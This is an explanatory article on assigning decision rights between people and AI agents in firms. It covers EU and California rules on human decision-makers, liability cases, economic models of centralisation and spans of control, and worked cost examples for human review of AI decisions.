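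Splitting the work among several AI agents doesn't help either. If one agent extracts facts from CVs, another scores them and a third sends the rejections, the European Commission would assess the three as one system. The Commission also warns that a firm that uses a general-purpose AI agent to rank applicants may take on the legal duties of a provider, as if it had built a high-risk system itself. The Commission's guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts, but a firm that ignores them is taking a risk.

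These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a firm whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months may lose the exemption. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date.

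*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, argues that the Act makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, and that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the recruiter has 72 seconds or ten minutes for each applicant. The Act separately requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

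### Medical necessity in California

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, goes furthest in reserving a decision for a person. When a health plan or insurer reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide. Software may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity.

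The statute also requires the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances, so a signature alone does not satisfy it. Any software that helps must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The statute sets no minimum time, but a doctor could not consider all of this in 1.2 seconds, the time ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors spent on a case. Cigna disputes that account.

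The prohibition lists denying, delaying and modifying care, but not approving it. An insurer might therefore let software approve routine requests and send the rest to doctors, though it would need legal advice first because the statute's wording about who makes a "determination" is broader. If 8,500 of 10,000 requests are routine and a proper review takes ten minutes, doctors would spend 250 hours reviewing the other 1,500, rather than 1,667 hours reviewing all 10,000. The state law doesn't cover patients in health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law prevents states from regulating those plans.

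In the register, these rules add a column. Here are four rows as an invented company might fill them in:

| Decision | Rule | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a loan to a consumer in the EU | GDPR Article 22; AI Act from December 2027 | Gather facts and score; refuse alone only under an exception |
| Reject a job applicant in the EU | GDPR Article 22; AI Act from December 2027 | Rank applicants, if a recruiter reads the files and can depart from the ranking |
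| Deny treatment as unnecessary in California | SB 1120 | Assemble the record and point out missing documents |
| Pay a $140 refund | None of these | Decide within the permitted range |

The last row uses the word "pay" because refusing an EU customer a refund the law entitles them to could count as a legal effect under Article 22. The company can avoid the question by letting the AI agent pay valid claims and pass every refusal to a person.

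### Who answers when an AI agent decides

For most decisions, no rule requires a human decision maker, but someone still has to answer for mistakes. Lawyers use "agent" in yet another sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of an agent as someone who consents to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent, so American law has generally treated it as a tool of whoever uses it.

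A firm is responsible for what its tools do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract without a person reviewing it. If an AI agent orders 5,000 blenders instead of 500, a supplier with no reason to suspect a mistake can usually hold the firm to the order.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim the airline's bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the same website said they could not. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected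 it, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But an airline that must honour what its software tells a customer would find it even harder to disown a ticket its software sold.

The vendor may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent (here meaning the company, not its software) because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Neither ruling decided whether the software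 discriminated.

### Why liability makes firms check, and when it doesn't

Since an AI agent has nothing of its own to lose, liability can only work through the people who deploy or build it.

Suppose an AI agent at a travel company refuses compensation claims, and 2% of its refusals are wrong. Each wrong refusal costs the customer $800 on average, so the expected harm is $16 per refusal. A human review costs $5 and catches half the errors, so it prevents $8 of harm. If the company has to pay for every error, it gains $3 from each review and will review the refusals.

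If only one wronged customer in four notices the error and pursues it, a review saves the company only $2, so the company stops checking, even though each review still prevents $8 of harm. It would check only if more than 62.5% of wronged customers collected compensation. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, which many customers would not do, and the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that very few patients appealed. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding four times the loss, but ordinary compensation covers only the loss itself.

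Some harm is hard to trace, even for a determined victim. A rejected applicant rarely knows who else applied, or whether software made the decision. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well against AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, helps in part by treating software as a product and letting courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't help someone who lost only a loan or a job.

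Liability also fails if the firm cannot pay for the harm, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Say an AI agent that schedules boiler inspections has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of missing a fault that does $20 million of damage. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, and a safeguard costing $5,000 a year would prevent it. A firm with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, or $1,000 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer checks the AI agent or charges more for a risky one.

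In earlier work, Shavell compared liability with safety rules set in advance. Rules work better when victims are unlikely to sue or firms cannot pay damages, while liability works better when the firm knows much more about its risks than a regulator does. By that reasoning, the case for a law on who decides is good for medical denials and much weaker for a refund on a blender.

### The dispute over mandatory human review

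The best argument for requiring human involvement is that the file may be wrong or incomplete in a way that only the affected person knows. A borrower may have repaid a debt that the credit agency still lists, and can take the complaint to someone with the authority to correct the error. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that oversight should cost a little at the start and save much more later, provided the human has a real job to do.

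That condition often fails. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse by making flawed systems seem legitimate. Some reviewers only add delay, as some of the monitors in Punjab did. The person who signs may also take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to change.

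How a firm uses its reviewers can matter more than how many cases they sign. A hypothetical lender refuses 2,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and pays reviewers $40 an hour. If reviewers rush through every refusal at three minutes each, the reviews cost $4,000. If they catch a fifth of the errors, they help 20 people. If the lender instead reviews refusals only on request, and 60 applicants ask, half of them wrongly refused, spending 15 minutes on each case costs $600. Careful reviewers can then help all 30 of the wrongly refused applicants who asked.

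But the other 70 get nothing, and they may be the people least able to complain. The lender could spend another $2,000 to carefully review 200 of the remaining refusals, picked at random. That would find only about seven more errors, but it would show the lender how often its AI agent is wrong about people who never complain. Where the law leaves the choice open, review on request plus a random sample is usually better than requiring a signature on every case. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, as SB 1120 does for medical denials, the firm has to pay for enough reviewers to do it properly.

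## Find who has the knowledge and what it costs to move

Once a firm has set aside the decisions that the law reserves for people, it has to work out what knowledge each remaining decision requires. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why this matters when he argued that no central planning board could run an economy well. He said the useful knowledge is spread among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle part of the day, some surplus stock, or a freighter about to sail half empty. Statistics can't replace this knowledge. A planner can add up the empty space on every ship, but a merchant with a cargo needs to know which ship has room, in which port, on which day. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

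Jensen and Meckling applied this reasoning inside the firm. Besides moving a decision right to whoever has the knowledge, a firm can move the knowledge to whoever has the right. In a market, trade brings the two together without anyone planning it, since a merchant who knows how to fill the freighter will pay the most for the space. But a store manager can't pay head office for the right to set prices, so someone at the firm has to assign it.

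If the right stays with someone who lacks the knowledge, the firm pays for poor information. If it goes to someone who knows more but wants something different, the firm pays for misaligned choices. Take an invented bakery chain that has to decide who sets the evening price of unsold bread. The figures are daily losses per store:

| Who sets the price | Poor information | Misaligned choices | Total |
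|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| District manager | $30 | $5 | $35 |
| Store manager | $10 | $15 | $25 |
| Shop assistant | $8 | $40 | $48 |

Head office can't see that it is raining outside one store, while the store assistant can but might sell cheap loaves to friends. The chain should keep moving the right to decide down from head office as long as each step reduces losses from poor information by more than it increases losses from misaligned choices, including the cost of supervision. Here, that means stopping at the store manager. The chain still loses $25 a day, because no assignment eliminates both kinds of loss.

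Some decisions are best made near the bottom of a firm and others near the top. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, but the chief financial officer probably knows best how much the firm should borrow. An AI agent has no natural level in the hierarchy, because its information depends on which records it can read. It may have more information than head office about yesterday's sales in every store, but less than the newest store assistant about the queue at the door.

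### Four questions for each decision

Based on Jensen and Meckling's argument, a firm can add four questions to its register. What does someone have to know to decide well? Who knows it now? Can that person record it before the decision is due? Can the AI agent use the record?

| Decision | What the decider must know | Who knows it | Recorded in time? | Usable by the AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
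| Reorder a popular kettle | Stock, sales, delivery times | The stock system | Yes, automatically | Yes |
| Refund a $140 blender | The order, the damage, how the warehouse packed it | The order system, the customer, a packer | All but the packing | Yes, apart from the packing |
| Cut the price of bread at 5 p.m. | Loaves left, weather, who is still in the street | The store manager | The street changes too fast | Partly |
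| Give a customer more time to pay | Payment history, whether the owner keeps promises | The account manager, after years of phone calls | Only roughly | A note reading "seems fine" is little help |

The third question is harder than it looks because, as Jensen and Meckling point out, nobody knows before a decision which fact will matter. To be sure of sending that fact, people would have to send a great many others too. The firm should count the cost of sending them all, even though after a bad decision the missing fact often seems like something anyone could have passed on in a minute.

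Suppose the packers at the blender warehouse notice 600 oddities a month, such as thin boxes or a loose pallet, and need two minutes to write each one down. That takes 20 hours, or $500 at $25 an hour. If three of the notes change a refund decision and each saves $100, the firm spends $500 to save $300. The note about the thin boxes cost only 83 cents, but the firm couldn't have gotten it without paying for the others.

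AI can change this calculation in two ways. First, if the packers can dictate each note in ten seconds, all 600 take 100 minutes and cost about $42, and an AI agent can read every one, which no team leader would do. Second, the agent can ask the packers about specific complaints. If 40 customers a month report a cracked jug, and a question about each takes the packers two minutes to answer, the answers cost about $33. Asking works only if the agent has some reason to suspect the packing, so the firm may have to tell it which facts tend to be missing from the records.

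The fourth question covers understanding as well as access. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and they note that buying a physics book doesn't transfer the knowledge in it. A firm can test this by giving the AI agent old cases with and without the relevant note. If the note about thin boxes never changes the agent's proposal, the agent hasn't acquired the knowledge, even though it has the file.

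People don't always have to put the knowledge into words, though. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) stress that AI can learn tacit knowledge, which people use but can't explain, from examples. A model trained on ten years of an account manager's decisions may learn which late payers eventually pay, even if the manager never wrote down a rule. They describe such knowledge as codifiable for machines but not for humans. Learning from examples helps the firm use this knowledge, but makes it harder for a reviewer to see what the agent relied on.

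### When headquarters should decide

If AI makes local knowledge easier to move, more decisions could go to the centre. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) work out when that would be worthwhile. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café franchise and the managers of two cafés. Each café belongs to either headquarters or its manager, and the owner decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. Everyone then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to what each adds.

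The model uses the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint earnings, to measure what each party adds. The value is a party's average contribution across every order in which the three parties could join the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of the orders, after headquarters but before the other manager in a sixth, and last in a third. These fractions determine how much of the return on extra effort each manager keeps.

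The coordination gain is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it directs only that manager's café. Local autonomy, a, is the share of the yield, from 0 to 1, that the manager could get from the café without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of learning local tastes yields $60 when a manager and headquarters run that one café, and a is 0.3. A manager who owns the café gets $10 (a sixth of the $60) plus $9 (half of the $18 that the hour would yield without headquarters), or $19 in total. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager loses the $9 but gets $10 multiplied by the coordination gain. (The remaining third is the same either way.) So if the gain is above 1.9, the manager has more reason to learn under central ownership.

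In general, centralizing is certain to produce more in total if the coordination gain exceeds 1 + 3a, because headquarters also puts in more effort when it owns the cafés. Centralizing can also produce more at a lower gain if headquarters' own effort matters a lot. If the managers could achieve nothing alone, a would be 0 and any gain above 1 would be enough.

This assumes that the manager's knowledge can move with the café. If it can't, as Hayek believed, owning the other café adds nothing when headquarters works with one manager, because the other café's ovens are useless without its own manager's knowledge. The coordination gain disappears but each manager still loses the $9, so the managers should own their cafés.

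Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines Hayek's case by making much of this knowledge transferable. AI can read old paper records, learn working habits from transcripts, and find patterns that nobody on site had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a certain customer loves peppermint ice cream, but now the till data show it. Once the knowledge can be moved, the condition of 1 + 3a applies again.

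### How many sites headquarters can handle

Knowledge that reaches headquarters still needs someone to process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar sites, of which headquarters can process only K in time to make decisions. Centralizing is then certain to pay if

coordination gain > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten sites and a at 0.3, the second part is 1 + 0.3 × 11/9, or about 1.37. The first part depends on headquarters' capacity:

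| Sites headquarters can process | Coordination gain must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 |

An AI system that lets headquarters process all ten sites instead of two therefore cuts the required gain by 80%, even if the cafés haven't changed.

The figure of 6.8 is so high partly because the model has headquarters own either every site or none. With a capacity of two, headquarters takes over all ten cafés and neglects eight. A real chain could centralize two cafés, or centralize coffee buying for all ten and leave the menus to managers. The condition makes more sense applied to one decision at a time. One van can serve several cafés, so delivery routes have a large coordination gain, and a manager can't do much about them alone. Choosing the soup of the day gains almost nothing from coordination, and a manager can do it well without help.

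Companies don't record the coordination gain or *a* in their accounts, so the thresholds are more useful for ranking decisions than for settling any one of them. If AI has recently made it easier for headquarters to follow every site, delivery routes are a better candidate for centralizing than the soup.

### What the model needs before it covers AI agents

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model assigns assets to people. AI only makes knowledge transferable and raises the number of sites headquarters can process. No AI agent in the model owns an asset or holds a decision right, so the model can't show that one should.

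To cover that case, the model would have to include the chance that the AI agent pursues something other than what headquarters wants, the cost of its mistakes, and the cost of checking it. It would also need a different account of effort, because the thresholds come from managers working harder when they keep more of the return, and owning an oven doesn't make an AI agent work harder.

The model implies that a manager who no longer chooses the menu has less reason to find out what the neighbourhood likes. If an AI agent chooses the menu from the manager's old records, its information goes out of date, and the firm may not notice until sales fall. The firm can reduce this risk by continuing to pay someone to collect local information.

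It also matters whom the AI agent works for. One agent at headquarters could set all ten menus, which would centralize the decision, or ten copies of it could each take instructions from a café manager, which would leave the decision with the managers. Readers can't tell these arrangements apart if the register entry lists only "AI agent", so it should also name the person who can change the agent's instructions.

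Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why some decisions may stay local even with very capable AI. Rare situations leave few records to learn from, and some decisions must be made faster than a message can travel to the centre and back. The law may require a local person, or customers may want one. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods, when past data are a poor guide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on what AI can learn and process to shrink as it improves, but a firm assigning decision rights this year has to base them on what its own AI agent can do now.

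### Knowledge also moves outward

Goldfarb argues in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that the same technology could instead move decisions away from headquarters. A franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to move, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without help from the chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly and widely, so headquarters would not be the only party with a good system.

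Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outward, but they think the benefits of coordination will still favour the centre where sites depend heavily on each other. Which view fits a business therefore depends on whose knowledge was harder to move before AI and how much its sites gain from acting together. Neither side has measured these across firms. Much of Goldfarb's case is also about people leaving large firms to run their own businesses, which is a different question from who decides within a firm.

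Older technology centralized some decisions and decentralized others. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff, and when to give away samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder Debbi Fields as saying, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." At about the same time, the department store chain J.C. Penney invested in satellite television, which Jensen and Meckling describe as a step towards decentralization. Central buyers in New York showed the goods on screen, and store managers, who knew local tastes, chose what to stock.

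Both chains had bought a way to send information over long distances, which Mrs. Fields used to send store data to the centre and J.C. Penney used to send the buyers' knowledge to the stores. A firm installing an AI agent can ask which way its own system will send information. Store managers can decide more if they can question the agent about suppliers and demand, but they will probably decide less if it mainly reports on the stores to head office.

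### Passing the hard cases up

Firms also have to decide who learns to solve which problems. Luis Garicano built the standard model of this in 2000. In it, front-line workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest to experts, an arrangement known as management by exception. The firm saves money because it doesn't have to teach everyone everything, but experts have to spend time answering questions.

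At a hypothetical insurer, each clerk receives 50 claims a day, settles 90% of them, and passes the other five to an expert, who spends 12 minutes on each. Each clerk therefore uses an hour of the expert's day, so an expert who works eight hours can support eight clerks. This number is the expert's span of control.

Now suppose software that finds the relevant policy terms lets the clerks settle 95% of claims. They pass on half as many as before, so the expert can support 16 clerks, and more decisions stay at the front line. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar change among nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

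If a chat tool instead halves the expert's time per question, the insurer may save on training and hire clerks who can settle only 80% of claims. Each clerk then passes on ten claims, which again take an hour of the expert's time at six minutes each. The expert still supports eight clerks but now decides twice as many claims. Bloom and colleagues give the example of ambassadors, who could once decide on war and peace because asking the capital took too long. They rarely make major decisions now that asking is easy.

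Span of control, the number of people who report to each manager, does not show who makes the decisions. The insurer's span of control is eight in both the first and last versions, although the clerks' share of decisions fell from 90% to 80%.

### What AI may do to spans of control

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this kind of hierarchy. If the agents know about as much as front-line workers, they take over routine work, and some people move from routine work to solving the problems the agents can't. If the agents know as much as the experts, they answer the hard questions too, and some experts move to routine work. Total output is higher when the agents can act alone than when they can only advise. But the least knowledgeable people do better when the agents can only advise, because the agents then help them without competing for their jobs.

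*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI makes convincing mistakes, which only someone with the right knowledge can catch. It considers AI that does the work itself and AI that helps a person do it, among both workers and experts. In all four cases, the span of control first shrinks and then widens as the AI improves.

That can happen when AI does the front-line work. In an invented example, an insurer has 80 clerks and 10 experts, a span of eight. AI takes on half of the clerks' work, all of it routine. The insurer now needs only 40 clerks, but the hard claims still need 10 experts, so the span falls to four. Later the AI improves, and the insurer hires clerks with more knowledge who can check its work. If only a fifth as many claims then reach the experts, two experts are enough, and the span rises to 20.

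Xu and colleagues therefore warn against cutting management layers before the AI is good enough, because firms may need experts most in the early stages. An insurer that expected a span of 20 from the start and kept only two experts would have had enough expert time for a fifth of its hard claims. The clerks or the AI would have settled the rest, even if the organization chart assigned those claims to experts.

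The insurer's choice of clerks also depends on where it uses the AI. If the AI does the clerks' work, Xu and colleagues find that the firm should hire fewer but more knowledgeable clerks, since they have to catch its mistakes. If the AI answers clerks' questions in place of an expert, or helps the experts answer faster, the firm can hire clerks who know less, but those clerks are also less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

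Some decisions may still need a manager however good AI gets. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) divides the time a manager spends on each worker into a routine part that AI can reduce and a fixed part for consequential decisions that can't easily be tested first. Suppose each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time, which allows a team of ten, and a fifth of that time is fixed. If AI halves the routine part, each worker takes 6%, and the manager can handle about 17 people. If AI removes the routine part completely, the fixed part alone limits the team to 50.

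Farach, who works at Microsoft, says that nobody has measured the fixed part in real firms. The same sum might apply to a person who supervises AI agents instead of workers, but Farach cautions that this needs its own test. In other models, AI flattens firms more simply. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) predicts fewer layers and wider spans, assuming that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people. Its cost of AI includes the risk of failures, so a firm with expensive failures may flatten much less.

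### Evidence from firms

The best evidence on who decides predates generative AI. Bloom and colleagues studied how much freedom plant managers at manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe had over investment, hiring, new products and sales, and how much freedom production workers had over their tasks and pace. They then compared firms with different kinds of technology.

Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which put data on orders, stock, machines and finance in one place. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Firms with internal data networks, which make it easier to ask questions and give instructions, gave both groups less autonomy. These results fit the model of the nurse and the ambassador.

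Firms that already trust their plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP systems, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major ERP vendor started. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, but distance should have little to do with how much they trust a plant manager. For the networks, they used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulation. The results became stronger with both methods, which supports reading them as cause and effect.

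An AI agent can act as either kind of technology. It can give a plant manager an answer that used to require a call to head office, or give head office a summary of every plant each morning. The study therefore doesn't predict how AI agents in general will affect authority, but it suggests looking at which use dominates.

Studies of AI itself have mostly counted layers and job levels. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) estimated the number of layers in more than 3,100 American public companies from the online résumés of 7 million employees, inferring which jobs rank above others from how people move between them. In a sample of 1,491 firms with 5,505 yearly observations, firms had fewer layers as the share of their job postings involving AI rose.

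The effect is small and uncertain. If the AI share of a firm's postings rises by five percentage points, the estimate implies about 3% fewer layers, or 0.3 of a layer in a company with ten. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is a weak standard. The layer counts also depend on the data and method. The average company has ten layers in this version of the study but six in another, in which Ewens and Giroud used 18.1 million résumés from 3,454 companies. Firms became flatter after adopting AI in both versions, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

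Farach cites a 2023 study by Tania Babina and co-authors that also found that firms that invested in AI had flatter structures, with proportionally fewer middle and senior employees. More recent research on generative AI finds declines in junior employment instead. Xu and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. Another found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior jobs by roughly 9 to 10% within six quarters. The older study largely reflects earlier kinds of AI, which may explain the difference. None of these studies shows who gained authority over the remaining work.

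### Fewer layers or different deciders

In *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, Goldman (2026) cites the consultancy Korn Ferry's finding that about 41% of employees say their companies cut management layers last year. Companies cut layers for many reasons besides AI, and the employees' answers don't show who now makes the decisions those managers made, though news reports often assume that more people get to decide in flatter firms.

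Suppose the bakery chain removes its district managers, who used to approve any price cut worth more than $500. Store managers, head office, or an AI agent might now approve these cuts. The data would show one fewer layer of management in all three cases, but the stores gain authority only if their own managers approve the cuts.

Authority can also move without any change in the layers of management. Mrs. Fields' stores still had managers after headquarters took over their baking schedules. A study based on the organization chart would have missed that these managers had lost most of their daily decisions.

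*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, published in *Management Science*, looks at both for a different technology, shared tools for planning and tracking work. It finds that after adopting these tools, firms had fewer managers per worker, became more decentralized, and were more likely to look for new managers who could work in a decentralized setting. The tools seem to have reduced how much supervision people needed. However, job requirements are an indirect measure of decentralization, since a company can ask for managers who delegate without giving them any decisions to delegate.

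No comparable study of AI agents seems to exist yet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say future research should examine whether AI adoption centralizes decisions within firms. Their early evidence is mostly about large firms gaining market share, but a large firm can still leave many decisions to its stores.

A company can answer the question for itself more easily than a researcher can. It can take the last hundred price cuts before the AI agent arrived and the most recent hundred since, and record who proposed, approved and actually decided each one. If store managers decided 70 of the first hundred and 30 of the second, they have lost authority, whatever happened to the number of managers. The company should also check what they knew in the 40 or so cases they no longer decide. If sales improve when managers overrule the AI agent, they probably know something that isn't in the records it can read.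 The company can then either add that knowledge to the records or give the decision back to the managers.

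## Price errors, checking and human time

Identifying who has the relevant knowledge shows who could decide well, but not whether giving them the decision is worth the cost. Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of delegation into monitoring, bonding (guarantees from the delegate) and residual loss, the cost of the errors and self-serving choices that remain. Their definition of monitoring includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes, as well as watching what the delegate does.

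| Cost | A human refund clerk | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Supervision, audits, spending limits, bonuses | Reviewers' time, logs, spending limits |
| Bonding | Insurance that repays the firm if the clerk steals | The vendor's promise to pay for errors, or restrictions the vendor builds in |
| Residual loss | Refunds to friends, honest mistakes | Wrong refunds that nobody catches |

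The last column leaves out bonuses because an AI agent has no interests of its own that a bonus could appeal to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a firm therefore has to rely on human review and built-in constraints. It also treats each permission as a trade-off, since an AI agent with wider permissions needs less review but can do more damage.

The company that runs the AI agent does have interests. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that secretly chooses the model and the amount of computing for each task. Suppose a vendor charges 10 cents per refund. It can use a model that costs 2 cents and errs in 10% of cases, or one that costs 8 cents and errs in 5%. The vendor earns 6 cents more per refund with the worse model, and the firm can't see which one it used. If the vendor owes a penalty for each wrong refund,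 it will prefer the better model once the penalty exceeds $1.20. Sreenivas and Larson find a similar threshold when the provider's pay depends on the quality of the output. Under either arrangement, the firm needs a way to detect errors.

### One refund, three arrangements

At a hypothetical refund desk, a person takes six minutes per case, which costs $4 at $40 an hour, and makes an error in 3% of cases. An AI agent costs 10 cents per case and makes an error in 5%. A person can check the AI agent's decision in three minutes, which costs $2 and catches 30% of its errors. Each error that gets through costs the firm L dollars.

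| Arrangement | Handling cost | Errors that get through | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | $0.10 | 5% | $0.10 + 0.05L |
| AI agent with a check | $2.10 | 3.5% | $2.10 + 0.035L |
| Person | $4.00 | 3% | $4.00 + 0.03L |

The check costs $2 per case and prevents 1.5 errors per hundred cases, so it pays once L exceeds $2 ÷ 0.015, or about $133. Using a person instead of the checked AI agent costs another $1.90 per case and prevents another 0.5 errors per hundred cases, so it pays once L exceeds $380. The AI agent alone is therefore cheapest when L is below about $133, the checked AI agent is cheapest between $133 and $380, and the person is cheapest above $380. If L is $250, for example, the AI agent alone costs $12.60 per case, the checked AI agent costs $10.85, and the person costs $11.50.

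L is the loss from a wrong decision, which can differ from the amount of the refund. If the desk wrongly pays $140 for a blender that works, it loses at most $140 and a little staff time, but if it wrongly refuses an honest customer, it might lose $500 of future business. This difference gives the desk an economic reason, besides the legal one, to let the AI agent pay claims on its own and send its refusals to a person.

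Small changes in the inputs can change which option is cheapest. If checks catch 50% of the AI agent's errors instead of 30%, errors remain in only 2.5% of cases. The checked AI agent is then cheaper and more accurate than the person, so it beats the person at every L. The AI agent alone is still cheapest when L is below $80. If checks still catch 30% but the AI agent errs in only 2% of cases, the AI agent alone is cheaper and more accurate than the person, so the person alone is never cheapest. Checking then prevents only 0.6 errors per hundred cases and is worth its cost only when L is above about $333.

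The example makes several simplifications. Every error costs the same, fixing a caught error costs nothing, and the checker never spoils a correct decision. Checks catch the same share of errors however good the AI agent is, although in practice that share tends to fall as errors become rare. Errors are also independent, although real copies of one AI agent can repeat the same mistake.

If someone has to redo each caught error at $4, the first threshold only rises from $133 to about $137. But if the checker wrongly reverses one in a hundred of the AI agent's correct decisions, 4.45% of cases end up wrong instead of 3.5%, and checking is never the cheapest option. The AI agent alone is then cheapest for errors that cost up to $195, and the person is cheapest above that. A firm that counts only the errors its checkers catch would miss these wrong reversals.

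The example also assumes that the firm can always buy another three minutes of a reviewer's time for $2. If a reviewer can do only 100 checks a day, and checking would save $15 on each of 100 waiting cases, then using a check to save $3 on another case means giving up a $15 saving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats human judgment as a finite supply and recommends sending cases to people according to risk.

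### How long a check should take

So far we have treated a check as all-or-nothing, but a reviewer can also stop early or keep looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average. Fixing it then takes ten minutes, but if the checker misses it, sorting it out later takes 600 minutes.

If the work still contains an error, each extra minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worth continuing until the chance that an error remains drops to 1 ÷ (0.2 × 590), or 0.85%. That takes about nine minutes for an AI agent that errs in 5% of cases and about four for one that errs in 2%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. A more accurate AI agent saves checking time here but doesn't reduce the number of errors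 left in the finished work, until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

Making errors easier to find helps with both. If showing the customer's photograph next to the order on the refund screen halves the time it takes to find an error, the share of cases with an escaped error also halves, to 0.42%.

All this depends on knowing how often the AI agent is wrong. To test this, Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs against company filings. In one set, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. The experiment covers only one AI reviewer. People may behave differently, and they also have their own reasons for checking less.

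### When the worker chooses how hard to check

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort to put into checking the AI's work, and redoes the task after finding an error. The worker weighs the chance of success against that effort. The firm cares more about success and bears only part of the effort.

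In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the firm. Take a worker for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5 points of effort, of which the firm bears 30%:

| Effect of delegating without checking | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Effort saved | +2.5 | +0.75 |
| Success rate down by 10 percentage points | −1.4 | −2.6 |
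| Total | +1.1 | −1.85 |

If a worker is bad enough at finding errors, even the first bit of checking isn't worth the effort. The worker then delegates to the AI without checking its output, and the firm loses, even though the worker knows how good the AI is.

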